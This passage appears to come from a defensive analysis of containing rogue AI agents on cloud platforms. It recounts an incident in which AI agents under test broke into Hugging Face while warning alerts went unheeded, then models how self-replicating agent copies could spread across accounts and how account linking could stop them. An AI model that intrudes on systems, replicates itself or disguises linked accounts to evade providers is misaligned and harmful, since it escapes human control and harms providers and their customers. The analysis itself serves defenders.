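The agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on machines that OpenAI had given them for a test, not on rented ones, so the incident can't show how a cloud provider's sign-up checks or quotas would perform. Unlike the mining cases, though, it has known dates for both the alerts and the attack.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates one early alert to 27 June. On-call staff investigated and advised that there was no need to stop the test. Another alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI took the affected system offline that day but resumed the tests on 7 July. The Hugging Face break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

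Hugging Face recognised the attack first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company credits its own AI-assisted monitoring and writes that it detected the intrusion earlier that week. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the first action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last about 108 hours later, at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off access. If "earlier that week" means Monday 13 July, most of those hours passed before Hugging Face recognised the intrusion.

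METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the start of the attack to 11 July, so Hugging Face's count probably includes preparatory activity. METR also found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and it doesn't know why. The attack may have been weakening before Hugging Face intervened.

OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and OpenAI identified its agents as the source on 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. It told the public on 21 July.

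OpenAI had therefore received an alert two weeks before the break-in began. As in the invented Saturday case, a faster alert would not have helped unless someone had acted on it. The break-in also began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

For the fake-identities incident, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) also credits an internal team with noticing unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems on 28 July. OpenAI and AISI knew what their machines were supposed to be doing, and Hugging Face was watching its own systems. A cloud provider knows less about a machine that a customer rents without explaining its purpose.

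### When copies multiply

Human operators can add accounts at a rate that doesn't depend on how many miners are already running. PURPLEURCHIN opened an average of 691 GitHub accounts a day in November 2022. If each had lasted two days, the number open at once would have levelled off at about 1,400. A population of agents could grow faster as it got larger, because every copy could look for more accounts.

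Suppose each copy runs in its own account, gains *a* new accounts a day and starts another copy in each. Accounts last *L* days on average, and the provider is equally likely to close one at any time. An account then leads to *a* × *L* new accounts before it closes, so the population grows if *aL* is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the expected number after *t* days is

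*N* = *N*₀ × exp((*a* − 1/*L*) × *t*).

The table starts with 100 copies and sets *L* at 10 days.

| Day | *a* = 0.05 (*aL* = 0.5) | *a* = 0.2 (*aL* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 22 | About 2,000 |
| 60 | 5 | About 40,000 |
| 90 | 1 | About 810,000 |

If a provider closes accounts after an average of ten days and each copy of an agent gains one new account every 20 days, the population halves every two weeks. If each copy gains one every five days, the population doubles every week. The provider could make even this faster-spreading population shrink by reducing the average time to closure to less than five days. It would not have to catch every copy or stop any of them from starting.

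The mining record gives a very wide range for *L*. AWS restricted some leaked keys within two minutes, while Parks kept mining for months, partly by replacing suspended accounts. The record gives no value for *a*, because mining software doesn't look for new accounts on its own.

Suitable machines would run out long before the population reached 810,000, because each copy would need its own account, and most of those accounts would need graphics processors if each copy ran its own model. A larger population would also attract more attention, so *L* would fall as the numbers rose. If *a* stayed at 0.2, growth would stop once the average account lasted only five days. The result could be a stable population that nobody manages to eliminate, which would still be a serious problem.

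Copies on paid accounts would also have to earn enough to pay for their computing. A machine with graphics processors at $10 an hour costs $240 a day, and even at Parks's rate of 28 cents per dollar of computing, mining would bring in only about $67. An agent might earn more from fraud, but it would still have to pay the provider, and a provider can refuse a payment more easily than it can prevent fraud somewhere else. Otherwise the agent would need accounts that someone else pays for, like those most of the miners used.

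### Closing linked accounts together

The model assumes that the provider closes accounts one at a time. But accounts often share a feature such as a network address, an unusual way of ordering machines or a payment card. GitLab began recording payment cards for this reason.

If a provider closes every linked account as soon as it finds one, adding accounts becomes risky for the agent, because each one gives the provider another chance to find the whole group. With *L* at 10 days, a provider would find one of 100 linked accounts after an average of 2.4 hours and close them all.

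In the faster case, each copy gains 0.2 accounts a day and has a daily risk of 0.1 that the provider finds it. A group of any size therefore has a two-thirds chance of gaining another account before the provider finds one of its members and closes them all. A group that starts with one account must gain a new one nine times in a row to reach ten. The chance of that is (2/3)⁹, or 2.6%, whereas the same rates led to 810,000 copies in the table. On average, a group has three accounts when the provider closes it.

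Perfect linking is unrealistic, however. If the provider can't connect a share *u* of new accounts to the accounts they came from, each of those new accounts starts a separate group. A group starts an average of *uaL* others before the provider closes it, so the number of groups grows only if *uaL* is greater than 1. When *aL* is 2, the agent has to make more than half of its new accounts look unrelated.

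PURPLEURCHIN's many Heroku accounts and Parks's quick return after each suspension suggest that providers often fail to link accounts, or link them too late. But Heroku could see how every account signed up and what it ran, so it should have been able to link them at least as well as Unit 42 did from outside.

Stolen accounts are harder to link because each belongs to a different customer with a different card and history. They have the intruder's behaviour in common, such as the pattern of orders that Microsoft saw in several hijacked subscriptions. A provider can't close the victims' accounts without taking down their legitimate services, but it could stop the intruder's new machines in all of them at once.

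Linking accounts can also hurt honest customers. Students at one university may share a network address, and a provider that closed all their accounts because one student was mining would wrongly close many of them. The provider could require two shared details before acting, but then more of an agent's accounts would pass as unrelated.

A provider can link only the accounts it can see. An agent with copies at five providers could lose every account at one and later return from the other four, unless the providers shared what they had found.
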